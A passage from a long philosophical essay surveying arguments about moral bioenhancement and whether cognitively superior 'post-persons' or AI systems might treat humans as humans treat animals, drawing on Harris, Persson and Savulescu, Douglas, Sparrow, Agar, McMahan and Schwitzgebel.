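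Several studies have cast doubt on how common this bias is, and on whether it is real at all. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found only a weak overall effect. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, Maier and colleagues repeated the study of Rokia and found no support for the effect. Moche and colleagues found that identifying a victim changed what donors felt but not what they gave, and *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between appeals featuring one victim and those featuring many. If donors never favoured Rokia, we can't learn much from a lesson meant to stop them from doing so.

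Even the original researchers suspected that deliberation might make people more generous toward victims who arouse little instinctive sympathy, such as foreigners or people of another race. As partial support, they cite a study of attitudes to people with AIDS. When a second task kept participants from thinking carefully, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients whom they blamed for catching the disease. When participants had time to think, liberals helped all patients equally, but conservatives still gave less help to those they blamed. The effect of careful thought seems to have depended on what people already valued.

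### Speciesism

Speciesism, a term the British psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970, means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Someone who doesn't hate animals, or even eat them, is still a speciesist if she thinks a pig's pain matters less than a human's equally severe pain just because of the pig's species.

In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber (2019) built a questionnaire to measure this attitude, with six statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans", and tested it in five studies. People's scores stayed much the same over four weeks. Those who scored high also tended to score high on racism, sexism and homophobia, and the scores helped to predict whether people would give money or time to help animals.

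The correlation with racism fits Harris's view, since a common habit of bad reasoning might underlie all these attitudes. His view fits less well with another finding by Caviola and his colleagues, that people valued members of some species less than others even when their beliefs about the animals' intelligence and sentience were taken into account. Surgeons changed how they treated babies once they accepted that babies felt pain, but someone who already believes that pigs feel pain and discounts it anyway has no such mistaken belief to correct.

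Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, compared children aged five to nine with adults. In two studies with a total of 622 participants, they asked people to choose between saving humans and saving animals, and varied the number of each. Children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. They cared less about pigs, but most still chose ten pigs over one human. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than a hundred dogs or a hundred pigs.

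Adults reason better than five-year-olds, so this result is a problem for anyone who expects speciesism to fade as reasoning improves. Wilks and colleagues conclude that people probably learn from their society to rank humans so far above animals. If so, socialization, which Harris recommends as a remedy, also teaches the bias. But a learned attitude may be easier to change than an innate one. Adults may also know something that children don't, such as how much a human being loses by dying.

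Animals can't protest this ranking, and they suffer all the harm it causes. If enhanced beings ranked us as adults rank pigs, we would be in the same position, and a hundred of us might count for less than one of them.

### Singer's expanding circle

The philosopher Peter Singer gives a reason to expect that better reasoners would not stop at such a ranking. He took the title of *The Expanding Circle* (1981) from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who described human benevolence as spreading from the family to the nation, then to all humanity and finally to animals. Singer thinks evolution gave our ancestors concern for relatives, for those who returned favours and for their own group, and that reasoning then extended that concern further than evolution alone would have.

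Singer's argument begins with people having to justify themselves to their neighbours. If I take more than my share of the food, I can't defend this to the others by saying that it is good for me, because each of them could say the same. I have to offer a reason that they could accept too, and in doing so I concede that my interests don't count for more than theirs just because they are mine. Once I have accepted this within my own group, I can ask why it should stop there. My group is one among many, just as I am one person among many, so our interests don't count for more just because they are ours. The same question arises about species, so Singer concludes that moral concern should extend to every being whose welfare our actions can affect.

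He compares reasoning to an escalator. We may step onto it for a limited purpose, but we can't decide in advance where it will take us. People first learned to count for practical reasons, and the logic of numbers led their descendants to square roots and much else that nobody had set out to find. On this account, a more capable reasoner would follow an argument further and find it harder to stop partway.

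Singer's argument is strong against anyone who wants to give an impartial justification but exempts himself from it. But in his account, people start giving reasons because their neighbours demand them and can make life unpleasant for anyone who refuses. Hens can't demand reasons, and we could not enforce such a demand on beings much more powerful than ourselves. Such beings might also be consistent without being impartial. They could say that every kind of creature should look after its own, a rule that would apply to everyone but be much better for them than for us.

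### Mistakes and preferences

Harris's view depends on these biases being mistakes that people can detect by reasoning. If the biases are preferences, better reasoning will only help people satisfy them more effectively.

The case is strongest where people already care about the victims. Slovic argues in *If I look at the mass I will never act* that insensitivity to the suffering of others is not why we ignore genocide, and he points to the extraordinary efforts people make to rescue someone in distress. If he is right, a donor who fails to consider how many people need help is failing by her own standards, and she would probably be grateful for the correction.

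But detecting an inconsistency doesn't settle how to remove it. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so we can say only that donors are inconsistent, not that they give too much to a named child or too little to anonymous ones. Someone who gave nothing to either would be consistent. For Harris's argument to work, then, better reasoning must raise our concern for neglected beings, not just lower our concern for favoured ones to match.

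Some biases survive reflection. Most parents would not be embarrassed to learn that they would save their own child before two strangers, and most adults who would save one person before a hundred pigs would probably stand by that too. Bernard Williams, a leading moral philosopher, defended putting humans first in *The Human Prejudice*. He knew Singer's argument and thought that loyalty to our own species was nothing like racism. If enhanced beings felt a similar loyalty to their own kind, Harris's view would require better reasoning to convince them that it was a mistake, and reasoning has not yet convinced most of us that ours is.

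## The case that motives must be improved, not only reasoning

Persson and Savulescu accept that better reasoning can weaken racism and other prejudices, but they don't think reasoning is enough. Someone may realise that her prejudice is baseless but still feel it, or know that she ought to help a stranger but not be motivated enough to do it. They therefore want to improve motives directly, by biomedical means if necessary. Their argument starts from how much damage a few badly motivated people can do.

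### Why it is easier to harm than to help

Persson and Savulescu claim that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good. Anyone with a car in a city could kill several people today by driving into a crowd. Hardly anyone will have the chance to save as many, because they would have to be in a position to rescue several people who were already in danger.

Harris called this claim "manifestly absurd". One of his counterexamples was Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped stop a man from blowing up an airliner in 2009. Persson and Savulescu reply that such opportunities are very rare and beyond our control. Charity is a harder case for them, since they accept that most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives by giving to the most cost-effective aid agencies. But donors can do this only because the world is so unequal and because other people have built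 the agencies. They say that for a fair comparison, we should imagine equally efficient agencies offering cheap ways to kill, and no laws to discourage anyone from using them.

Persson and Savulescu also compare spreading smallpox with eradicating it. The World Health Organization's eradication campaign took ten years and had to reach every country. They think that a coordinated release of a modified virus in every major airport could kill at least as many people as the campaign saved, and much faster. Their general explanation is that a person's life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them may be enough to end it.

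They also argue that a single killing does more harm than a single rescue does good, because the killing alone deprives the victim of the rest of her life, whereas a rescue is only one of countless things a person needs to live hers. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of a benefit, which is making someone better off than she would have been without the act. A drowning woman would have lost the rest of her life if nobody had pulled her out, so by that definition her rescuer has given her all of it. But their argument doesn't need this step, because it is enough that chances to destroy are much more common than chances to save.

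The same asymmetry exists between humans and the animals in their power. A farmer can kill thousands of hens by shutting off the ventilation in their shed, but giving them decent lives takes daily work. Beings much more powerful than us could presumably kill us just as easily, and helping us flourish would take them more effort.

### The few who are malevolent and the many who are indifferent

In the mid-twentieth century, a few states gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century perhaps millions of people will gain comparable power through biological weapons and other new technologies. Even if only a tiny fraction of people are immoral enough to want to use it, a huge population will include some of them. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so give them better weapons sooner.

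Persson and Savulescu call the worst possible result Ultimate Harm, which means making worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever. Harris objects that if one person could destroy the world in an instant, a good person could save it just as quickly by killing the would-be destroyer. Persson and Savulescu answer that somebody else might try again the next day. A destroyer has to succeed only once, and nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

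Persson and Savulescu worry about what humans might do to everyone, but their reasoning applies at least as well to superior beings. If there were a thousand post-persons, each able to wipe us out, the kindness of 999 would not help us much unless they could restrain the last one. Rakić and Crutchfield try to predict what morally enhanced beings would typically be like, so their predictions don't address this danger.

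However, malevolence explains very little of the harm the strong do to the weak. Few of the people who keep hens in battery cages, or buy the eggs, wish them any harm. Persson and Savulescu agree with Harris that incompetence and stupidity are dangerous too, and they mention negligence, but they focus on wickedness because they want to show that moral enhancement is needed. If an enhancement removed all malice from a group of superior beings but left them indifferent to us, we could still end up much like the hens, so we would also need them to care about us.

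### Strengthening altruism and the sense of justice

Harris doubts that people need more feeling. In *How to Be Good* (2016), he says that feeling little sympathy for the global poor would not be a moral problem for him, because "I just have to know what's right". For weakness of will, he recommends something like "stiffening the sinews". In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu reply that this metaphor can only mean becoming more motivated. A weak-willed person might act if she felt more sympathy for the people she could help. Some psychopaths may know that they ought to help but feel no sympathy.

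Persson and Savulescu define altruism as both vividly imagining what it is like to be someone else and wanting that person to feel well and not suffer. Imagination alone is not enough, since a skilled torturer may be very good at it. They add a sense of justice because concern for others can turn into favouritism, and anger can be excessive or fall on people who don't deserve it. Harris worries that tampering with such dispositions might weaken family ties. Persson and Savulescu reply that this would happen only where those ties lead to nepotism and the like, and that it would be no loss.

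They also chose these two dispositions because they think both have a biological basis, so that drugs or genetic changes could in principle change them. They point to similarities between identical twins, and to the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's claim that women generally have more empathy than men. They suggest making men in general more like women in this respect, and say that if the difference follows gender, this is surely good evidence that it is biological. It isn't very good evidence, because upbringing also differs between the sexes. In many countries, for example, women are much more likely than men to wear skirts, and that difference is cultural.

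A more troubling problem is that our sense of morality evolved largely for use within our own group, as Persson and Savulescu themselves believe. They suspect that anti-racism often hides a xenophobia that can break out when resources run short, citing the violence of the 1990s in Yugoslavia and Rwanda. If natural altruism is mostly for insiders, increasing it might only make people more devoted to their own kind. A stronger sense of justice might not help outsiders much either if it consists largely of gratitude and anger at what others have done to us, since some outsiders, such as hens, have done us neither favours nor wrongs.

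Persson and Savulescu's partial answer is to enhance the capacity to feel more sympathy "in response to reasons for it". They admit that sympathy is often too narrowly focused on suffering we can see, and say that people also need sound judgement about what is best overall. Under this proposal, people would have to judge whom to care about, and sympathy would make them act on that judgement. This is closer to Harris's view than their long dispute might suggest, and Harris has come to say that they are not so far apart. If sympathy depends on judgement in this way, strengthening motives would do little for animals, or for us, unless the more capable beings had already concluded that less capable ones deserve concern.

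### Weakening the emotions that get in the way

Douglas proposes weakening the counter-moral emotions, such as racial aversion and the impulse to violence. This lets him avoid saying which motives are best. Philosophers who think morality consists of correct reasoning and those who think it consists of sympathy can both welcome the proposal, since rage is likely to impair reasoning as well as sympathy.

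Douglas also considers these emotions a realistic target. He doubts that anyone will soon understand how the brain produces a belief in Kant's moral theory. But in 2008 he cited research linking aggression to a particular gene and to the neurotransmitter serotonin, and racial aversion to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. This suggested to him that treatments might be possible within a century. He may still be right, although many findings linking single genes to behaviour have since failed to replicate.

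In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2011) imagines a judge named James who grew up among racists. James knows that his upbringing still makes him recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants. A drug could reduce the bias. The example is a good reply to Harris's view that racists mainly need better information, because James already has it. Douglas adds that a treatment needn't remove the cause of an emotion to work. Painkillers relieve pain without curing the injury, and people can lose their fear of spiders through gradual exposure without changing any belief about spiders.

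He also cites studies in which people's automatic bias against another race was unrelated to whether they held stereotyped beliefs about it. Psychologists have since questioned how well tests of automatic bias predict what people do, so these studies support his argument less than they did in 2011, though the example of the judge doesn't depend on them.

Douglas's approach would probably do more for a hated minority than for a neglected species. Most people feel no hostility towards pigs, and many like them, so a drug that reduced hostility would not change how pigs are farmed. If superior beings felt nothing towards us, they too would have no counter-moral emotion to weaken.

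Douglas takes seriously Harris's objection that such drugs might make people worse. Strong sympathy for victims is good in a charity worker but may be bad in a judge, so the emotions would need fine-tuning. The people doing the tuning might also have terrible values. Heinrich Himmler believed that morality required him to exterminate the Jews, and he would have regarded a drug that suppressed sympathy for them as a moral improvement. In 1969 the Yale physiologist José Delgado described how he had stopped a charging bull by stimulating its brain, and hoped that the technique would help create a "less cruel, happier, and better man". Within months, other scientists were defending brain stimulation as a way to quell civil rights riots.

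Douglas replies that medical treatments are often crude and risky too, and that we respond by using them carefully. He also points out that parents work directly on their children's emotions when they punish hitting and praise sharing, and it is far from obvious that this usually makes children worse.

### What the drugs have done so far

In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, Robert Sparrow observes that the case for moral bioenhancement extrapolates from a small number of drug studies. One of the drugs, citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases serotonin activity, seemed to make people more reluctant to cause harm. Another, oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, seemed to make them more trusting and generous.

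Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010), in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, compared the effects of a single dose of citalopram with those of a placebo and another drug in healthy volunteers. The volunteers judged moral dilemmas, such as whether someone may kill one innocent person to save five. On citalopram, they were more likely to call the killing forbidden, but only when the harm was vivid and personal. They also played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. On citalopram, they rejected fewer unfair offers.

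These results are awkward for Persson and Savulescu, who want more altruism and a stronger sense of justice, because the drug made people less willing to hurt someone and therefore less willing to punish unfairness. Whether it improved their moral judgement depends on one's view of killing one person to save five. The drug also didn't have this effect on judgements about less vivid harms, and people who buy animal products don't see most of what is done to farm animals.

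A second experiment, which Crockett and colleagues published in 2015 as *Dissociable effects of serotonin and dopamine on the valuation of harm in moral decision making*, used real pain. Of its 175 participants, 89 received either citalopram or a placebo, and the rest were in a parallel test of another drug. Participants chose between a smaller sum of money and a larger sum that came with more electric shocks, either for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. According to University College London, where Crockett's team did the work, people on the placebo gave up an average of 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare the stranger. People on citalopram gave up 60p and 73p, and delivered about 35 fewer shocks to the stranger over the whole session.

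That is a large effect for one pill, and the stranger could not retaliate. But citalopram made people more averse to pain in general, not more altruistic. With or without it, they paid roughly a quarter more to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. The stranger was presumably someone much like them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the drug would have protected a foreigner, let alone an animal.

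Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2011) tested concern for outsiders in *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism*. In five experiments, Dutch men inhaled either oxytocin or a placebo, then completed tasks comparing their attitudes to Dutch people with their attitudes to Germans or Arabs. In two of the experiments, they considered whether to sacrifice one man, who had either a Dutch or a foreign name, to save several others. De Dreu and colleagues concluded that oxytocin made the men favour their own group and, to a lesser extent, think worse of others. If so, a drug that people had hoped would make us kinder in general may increase a bias that harms outsiders.

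Later studies have had mixed results. Salomon Israel and colleagues (2012) found that oxytocin made people cooperate more both within their own group and with a larger collective that included other groups. Nina Marsh and colleagues (2017) asked 183 people in Germany to donate money to people in need, half of them refugees and half natives. Participants with little xenophobia already favoured the refugees, and oxytocin increased this preference. More xenophobic participants generally gave refugees no more on oxytocin alone, but their donations to refugees rose by 74% when they also learned how generous their peers had been.

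All of these oxytocin findings may be unreliable. Hasse Walum and colleagues (2016) estimated that a typical study of the hormone in healthy people had about a 16% chance of detecting an effect of average size, and a literature made up of such studies will contain many flukes. When Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated the best-known experiment on oxytocin and trust with 677 men, they found no effect under the original conditions.

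If Marsh's results are right, oxytocin mostly strengthened whatever concern people already had or could pick up from those around them. Sparrow makes a similar point about more familiar drugs in *Better Living Through Chemistry*. A few beers can make people loving or brave, and ecstasy can make them compassionate, but acting for the right reasons means helping people who need it and not helping in the same way when they don't. He remarks that a drug would have to be very good to make us love only what deserves it. Persson and Savulescu's definition of enhanced sympathy requires something close to that, and neither citalopram nor oxytocin comes close to producing it.

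### Whether cleverness should wait

Effective moral enhancement would therefore take much more research. Elizabeth Fenton argued in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), before Gordon and Ragonese did, that delaying cognitive enhancement also delays the moral enhancement that was supposed to make it safe.

Fenton thinks Persson and Savulescu exaggerate the risks and underrate the benefits. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, assuming that life is already good and science can improve it only slightly. Fenton replies that this may be true of the lucky, but people who live with disease, disability or failing crops have much more to gain. Fenton adds that refusing enhancement could also be deadly if it left us unable to deal with climate change.

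Persson and Savulescu answered a similar charge from Harris by denying that they had ever proposed a halt. They say that because they consider moral enhancement urgent, it would hardly be coherent to delay the science it depends on. They ask why we can't use cognitive enhancement to speed up scientific research and direct some of that research towards improving motives. They had said only that scientific progress was worse "in one respect". Fenton's reading had some basis, though. She quotes their statement that it would be bad for us if knowledge kept growing even by traditional means, and they later speculated that technological development has been harmful on balance since it gave us the means of Ultimate Harm, so long as we can't handle those means responsibly.

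Pursuing both kinds of enhancement at once avoids the contradiction, but there would still be a period in which some people were much cleverer than before but morally no better. Gordon and Ragonese's plan to enhance only the relevant researchers first would keep that group small. The period would be dangerous for weaker beings, because the enhanced people might be the only ones able to improve their own motives, and whether they did so would depend on the motives they already had.

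### The freedom to fall

Harris has another objection, which would apply even to a perfect drug. He likes to quote Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks good conduct is worthless without the freedom to do wrong, and that this freedom may be more precious than life. If he is right, beings that could not mistreat us would deserve no moral credit for treating us well.

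Persson and Savulescu reply that good people today already lack this freedom in one sense. Most of us could not bring ourselves to drown a kitten for fun, and nobody thinks this makes us robots or takes away the value of our kindness. They say a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now. Douglas adds that some treatments would make people freer. A drug that removed the judge's racial bias would remove an obstacle to his acting on his own considered judgement.

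Persson and Savulescu also borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In it, you weigh the reasons for and against an act and decide to do the right thing. Unknown to you, a mechanism in your brain would have forced you to choose rightly if you had been about to choose wrongly. You could not have decided otherwise, but the mechanism did nothing, and you deserve as much praise as someone without it. Harris compares this to being in a room that you don't know is locked, and says that you aren't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but answer that if you want to stay, you still stay freely.

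This seems right as long as the mechanism never intervenes. If it does, the person was about to do wrong, and it would be odd to praise him for what the mechanism made him do. Persson and Savulescu don't count the mechanism as moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives. So whether an agent that can't do wrong is acting morally depends on what stops it from doing wrong. If its own concern for others rules out cruelty, it is acting morally. If something else would stop it from being cruel, we need to know whether it would have been cruel otherwise.

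A weaker party is safe whether the stronger one is kind or only restrained, as long as the restraint holds. For example, a prisoner is equally safe with a guard who would never hit him and one who would if there were no camera in the corridor. If the camera breaks, he has good reason to care which guard is on duty. But a kind guard can become bitter after years in the job, so a sensible prisoner would want the camera as well.

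### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu developed Frankfurt's mechanism into an imaginary computer they call the God Machine. It monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, rape or torture, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. It leaves lesser wrongs such as petty theft alone, because interfering with freedom is itself bad and can be justified only if it prevents something worse.

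Harris finds the idea horrific and says the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from cheating on their taxes. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes parents torturing their young daughter and asks why anyone should have to learn about good and evil at such a cost. They think the freedom to commit such acts has almost no value compared with the harm to the victims.

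This is surely right for the victims. A girl whose parents can't torture her has little reason to mind that they lost a chance to be virtuous. But the God Machine would protect only those whose suffering counts as a grave wrong. Persson and Savulescu want a permanent ban on "killing and torturing innocent and non-consenting people", and they don't mention animals. Slaughterhouses could stay open under the machine they describe. The machine also wouldn't make anyone feed the hungry, because it only blocks certain acts.

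Harris asks who would regulate the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest an elected assembly that could review borderline cases, but the machine would prevent its members from lifting the ban on killing and torture. They defend this limit by noting that Hitler came to power democratically. A permanent ban would very reliably protect a weak group that it covered from the beginning, but a group the founders had overlooked would depend on the assembly for protection and would probably have no vote there.

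### Who shapes the motives

Sparrow objects to the machine for a different reason. He draws on Philip Pettit, a political philosopher who defines freedom as not being under anyone else's power. Pettit imagines a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Sparrow says the God Machine likewise dominates everyone, including people who never think of doing wrong, because it could use the same techniques to control any of their choices.

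Harris compared life under the machine to slavery. Persson and Savulescu reply that laws also restrict what we may do, and we don't call ourselves slaves in a decent state. This doesn't fully answer Sparrow's objection, because people can break a law or campaign to repeal it, while the machine would prevent both for the acts on its permanent list.

Sparrow has the same worry about more ordinary forms of moral bioenhancement. A teacher who tries to make a pupil kinder has to be able to justify what she teaches, and the pupil may argue back and change the teacher's mind. Someone who alters another person's motives with a drug treats that person as an object, and the only question is whether the drug works. Sparrow makes an exception for people who choose to take such a drug, since doing so may make them more autonomous.

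Sparrow also doubts that anyone would use this power well. If humanity is too immoral to be trusted with its existing technology, it is hard to see why we should trust it with a technology for changing motives. Governments could more easily use it to make people docile than to make them good. Rulers might use bogus science to claim that they are morally enhanced and so entitled to their power, and even genuine science might lead people to argue that the enhanced should have more votes. Sparrow thinks that only a society of educated citizens who respect one another's rights could use moral enhancement safely, and that such a society probably wouldn't need it. This underestimates Persson and Savulescu's argument about small numbers, since even a very decent society may contain a few people who want to kill everyone else.

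If Sparrow and Pettit are right about freedom, the weak should want more from the strong than good treatment. A well-loved dog has a pleasant life, but that life depends on its owner's continuing goodwill. Morally enhanced beings might look after us better than we look after dogs, but we would still live at their discretion.

We might try to avoid this by choosing their motives before they became powerful. But then we would be the ones dominating them, at least at first, and we would have to decide whether to keep the ability to change their minds. We could not correct our mistakes without it, but keeping it would give them a legitimate complaint against us, which they might feel especially strongly if their sense of justice had been strengthened.

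## The case that morally perfect superiors could still sacrifice us

Rakić relies on stronger wills to protect the weak, Harris on better reasoning, and Persson and Savulescu on better motives. Agar's argument is the hardest for optimists to answer because he grants all of this. He assumes that post-persons would never abuse their power and would treat mere persons exactly as they deserve. He thinks they might still use us in lethal experiments without wronging us, because we might deserve less protection once they existed. Moral reliability makes a being less likely to wrong us, but it wouldn't protect us from harms of this kind.

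He compares this to a well-run response to climate change. If too little food and shelter were left, officials might share it out fairly and some people would still die. Those people could not complain about the officials, but they could complain about whoever had caused the shortage. Likewise, Agar thinks we could not object to post-persons who sacrificed us, only to the people who had created them. His argument has five steps:

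1. Enough cognitive enhancement would probably produce beings of higher moral status than ours.
2. Their status would make it permissible to sacrifice us for their benefit, which nobody may do now.
3. They would find many occasions to do so.
4. We would probably not get enough in return to make up for it.
5. Nobody has a duty to create such beings, so we ought not to risk creating them.

Agar doesn't claim to be certain of any of this, but he thinks the harm would be so bad that a moderate probability of it is reason enough to avoid the risk.

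### Whether anyone could rank above a person

Buchanan denies the first step because he treats personhood as a threshold, beyond which better reasoning doesn't raise a being's moral status. His "moral equality assumption" is that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. People vary a great deal in how well they reason about what to do, but on his view a prudent judge has the same status as a reckless gambler.

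Agar replies with Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement beyond a strong threshold makes any difference, while much larger improvements beyond a weak one might, even though moderate ones don't. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. It treats an intermediate student who only just escaped the introductory class the same as one who almost made the advanced class. All existing humans might be like the intermediate students. We would be equal to one another whether the threshold were strong or weak, so our equality doesn't rule out a higher class.

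Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, reports another objection to strong thresholds, from Stan Husi. Losing a little rationality could drop someone below the threshold and drastically lower her moral status, while gaining any amount would not raise it. Husi finds this too implausible to take seriously. But such asymmetries are common. A ladder slightly too short to reach a window is useless, and one twice as long as necessary is no better than one that just reaches.

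Still, the asymmetry needs a reason, and Buchanan's is that persons can hold one another accountable. The philosopher David DeGrazia doubts that accountability is all or nothing. A well-trained dog is accountable for a few things, such as coming when called, and beings who were hardly ever biased or weak-willed might regard our accountability as similarly slight. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, summarizes DeGrazia's view as being that they would be as justified in ranking themselves above us as we are in ranking ourselves above animals. Wilson points out that this presupposes that Buchanan's moral equality assumption is false. The two cases also seem to differ, because a dog can't ask why it has to come, but we could ask post-persons why they were experimenting on us and understand that they owed us an answer.

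Recent writing on artificial minds has revived the view that persons have a special moral status. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that whatever gives a being its status should be as important as the status itself, and that gaining the slightest sentience is too small a change to raise a being's status dramatically. On this view, equal respect depends on personhood. But a tiny improvement in reasoning could also turn a being into a person, so a sharp threshold at personhood faces much the same difficulty.

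According to Gray, Buchanan worries that even if we had equal status, enhanced people might exclude the rest of us from their joint projects, as bridge players might exclude people who can only play Go Fish, or might manage our lives for our own good. Either would be a serious loss, but neither would amount to treating us as laboratory animals.

### Degrees of inviolability

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, rejects the objection that no status could be higher than that of persons because persons are already inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit of others. He argues that hardly anyone believes persons are literally inviolable. Most people would accept killing one innocent person if it were the only way to stop others from murdering a very large number. They think every being is violable to some degree, animals for almost any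 human purpose and adult humans only in extreme circumstances.

He argues that an absolute ban on torture would in any case be arbitrary. Some act only just counts as torture, and a very slightly milder one doesn't. The ban would forbid the first even to prevent a catastrophe, while the second might be permissible, although the difference to the victim is trivial.

McMahan then imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. They also live longer and are capable of much greater well-being. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save about 1,000 others from being murdered. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 supra-persons, or even 900, might be enough to justify killing one ordinary person. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

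These figures show that a higher status is conceivable, but not that it would put us in much danger, since few of us will ever be in a position where our death would save 900 or 1,000 others. To show that it would, Agar needs a much larger difference in how easily someone could justify sacrificing us.

McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that more of our existing capacities would not be enough. But our own higher capacities seem to have emerged from combinations of simpler ones that animals already had, so he thinks enhancing ours might also produce something new. His suggestions include an ability to experience other individuals' mental states while reflecting on them from one's own point of view, and the kind of free will that many people believe we have and many philosophers deny.

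McMahan calls the view that there is only one threshold, with all of us safely above it, "too congenial to be true". We have reason to be suspicious of a belief that suits us so well, but such beliefs are sometimes true, and he concedes that his speculations prove nothing.

### Statuses we could not understand

In *Still afraid of needy post-persons*, Agar (2013) thinks that if moral status depends on a cognitive capacity, we should expect to find it hard to say what would earn a status higher than ours. Really understanding Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that arithmetic contains truths it can't prove, requires being able to go through the main steps of the proof. Similarly, he thinks that anyone who really understood the reasoning that made post-persons special could do some of it, however badly, and so would be a post-person. He compares us to mice, which would have to be persons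 to understand why persons have a higher status than mice.

Agar admits that our inability to describe a higher moral status is just as compatible with there being none. He therefore suggests deferring to beings who could understand the matter better, as he does in mathematics. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. The philosopher Michael Smith holds that true moral claims are the ones people would accept if they were ideally rational and informed. Cognitively enhanced beings would not reach that ideal, but Agar thinks they would be closer to it than we are.

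Post-persons would gain a great deal from concluding that they outrank us, whereas mathematicians gain nothing from the value of 0.999 recurring. Agar requires post-persons to be sincere, but many slaveholders sincerely believed they were superior. A sceptical student can also ask a mathematician for a proof and learn to follow it. On Agar's account, we could never follow the reasons for a higher status, so we could not detect a mistake in them.

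There are no post-persons to defer to yet, so Agar has to predict what they would conclude. He points out that some abilities have a limit. Someone could in principle know English perfectly by knowing everything its speakers collectively know. Mathematics has no such limit, and he thinks practical reasoning is more like mathematics. Many philosophers recognize three levels of moral status, held by rocks, sentient animals such as sheep, and persons. Since there are three levels in the range of minds we know, and the range above us is endless, Agar thinks there is probably a fourth. He compares this to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and considers his own argument stronger, because he has three examples to extrapolate from and those scientists have only one inhabited planet.

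Rocks, sheep and persons are very few examples from which to infer a fourth level of moral status. Crutchfield also relied on only three, dogs, chimpanzees and people, to argue that concern widens with status. A railway might carry babies free and charge children half fare and adults full fare, but that wouldn't imply that people who live to 200 should pay double. The three levels also don't seem to depend on different amounts of the same capacity. Sheep rank above rocks because they can feel, and persons rank above sheep mostly because they can reason. If a fourth level exists, it may require yet another capacity, in which case the endless room for better reasoning doesn't make such a level more likely.

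The philosopher Michael Hauskeller makes a related objection. He thinks talk of status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. A rock has no status because it can't feel or think, so nothing we do can hurt it. On this view, greater intelligence raises a being's status only if it makes a moral difference, and anyone who thinks it does should be able to say what that difference is. Agar could answer that we aren't clever enough to say, but any group could use the same answer to defend a claim of superiority over another.

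### Three routes to a higher standing

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's more recent essay *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways a future being might matter more than we do. One is to have much more of something that already counts, such as happiness, rationality or the capacity to flourish in friendship and creative work. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) gives the example of an AI system that could feel a trillion times more pleasure than any human. The question is whether rescuers should save it from a fire before us, as they would save a baby before a dog.

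Schwitzgebel sees the same difficulty here as Buchanan. We don't give moody people more consideration than calm ones because they feel more joy and misery, or favour people who reason better than their neighbours. To deserve more consideration than us, a superhuman being might therefore have to exceed us by so much that the difference became one of kind. Or it might have equal status but still get priority in practice because it had more at stake. Utilitarians usually save a human before a mouse for this reason, even though they count equal interests equally.

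The second possibility is a capacity we can't conceive of, just as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel admits he can describe this only abstractly. But he says that anyone who thinks several different features give beings moral standing has no clear reason to think humans have all of them. His argument supports the possibility of Agar's fourth level without relying on a trend, though it doesn't help us estimate how likely that level is.

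The third possibility is that we could be sacrificed even if no individual outranks us. Schwitzgebel imagines an artificial person who can split into a hundred copies and later merge them again. If each person counts equally, it is unclear whether this being should count as one person, a hundred or something in between. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, adds that individual rights depend on there being stable persons to count. If the being counted as a hundred, even those who believed in strict equality could give it priority over us. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025) considers a similar possibility, that the combined interests of insects might outweigh ours even though no single insect outranks a human.

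### From emergencies to opportunities

Even if post-persons had a higher moral status than ours, it would not follow that they could use us as we use animals. But in a supreme emergency, it may already be permissible to sacrifice a few persons to prevent great harm to many, such as some workers at a nuclear power plant to save the nearby town. If post-persons were present, we would be more likely than they would to be sacrificed. Agar thinks this alone might be tolerable, because such emergencies are rare and the scientific progress post-persons made might adequately compensate us.

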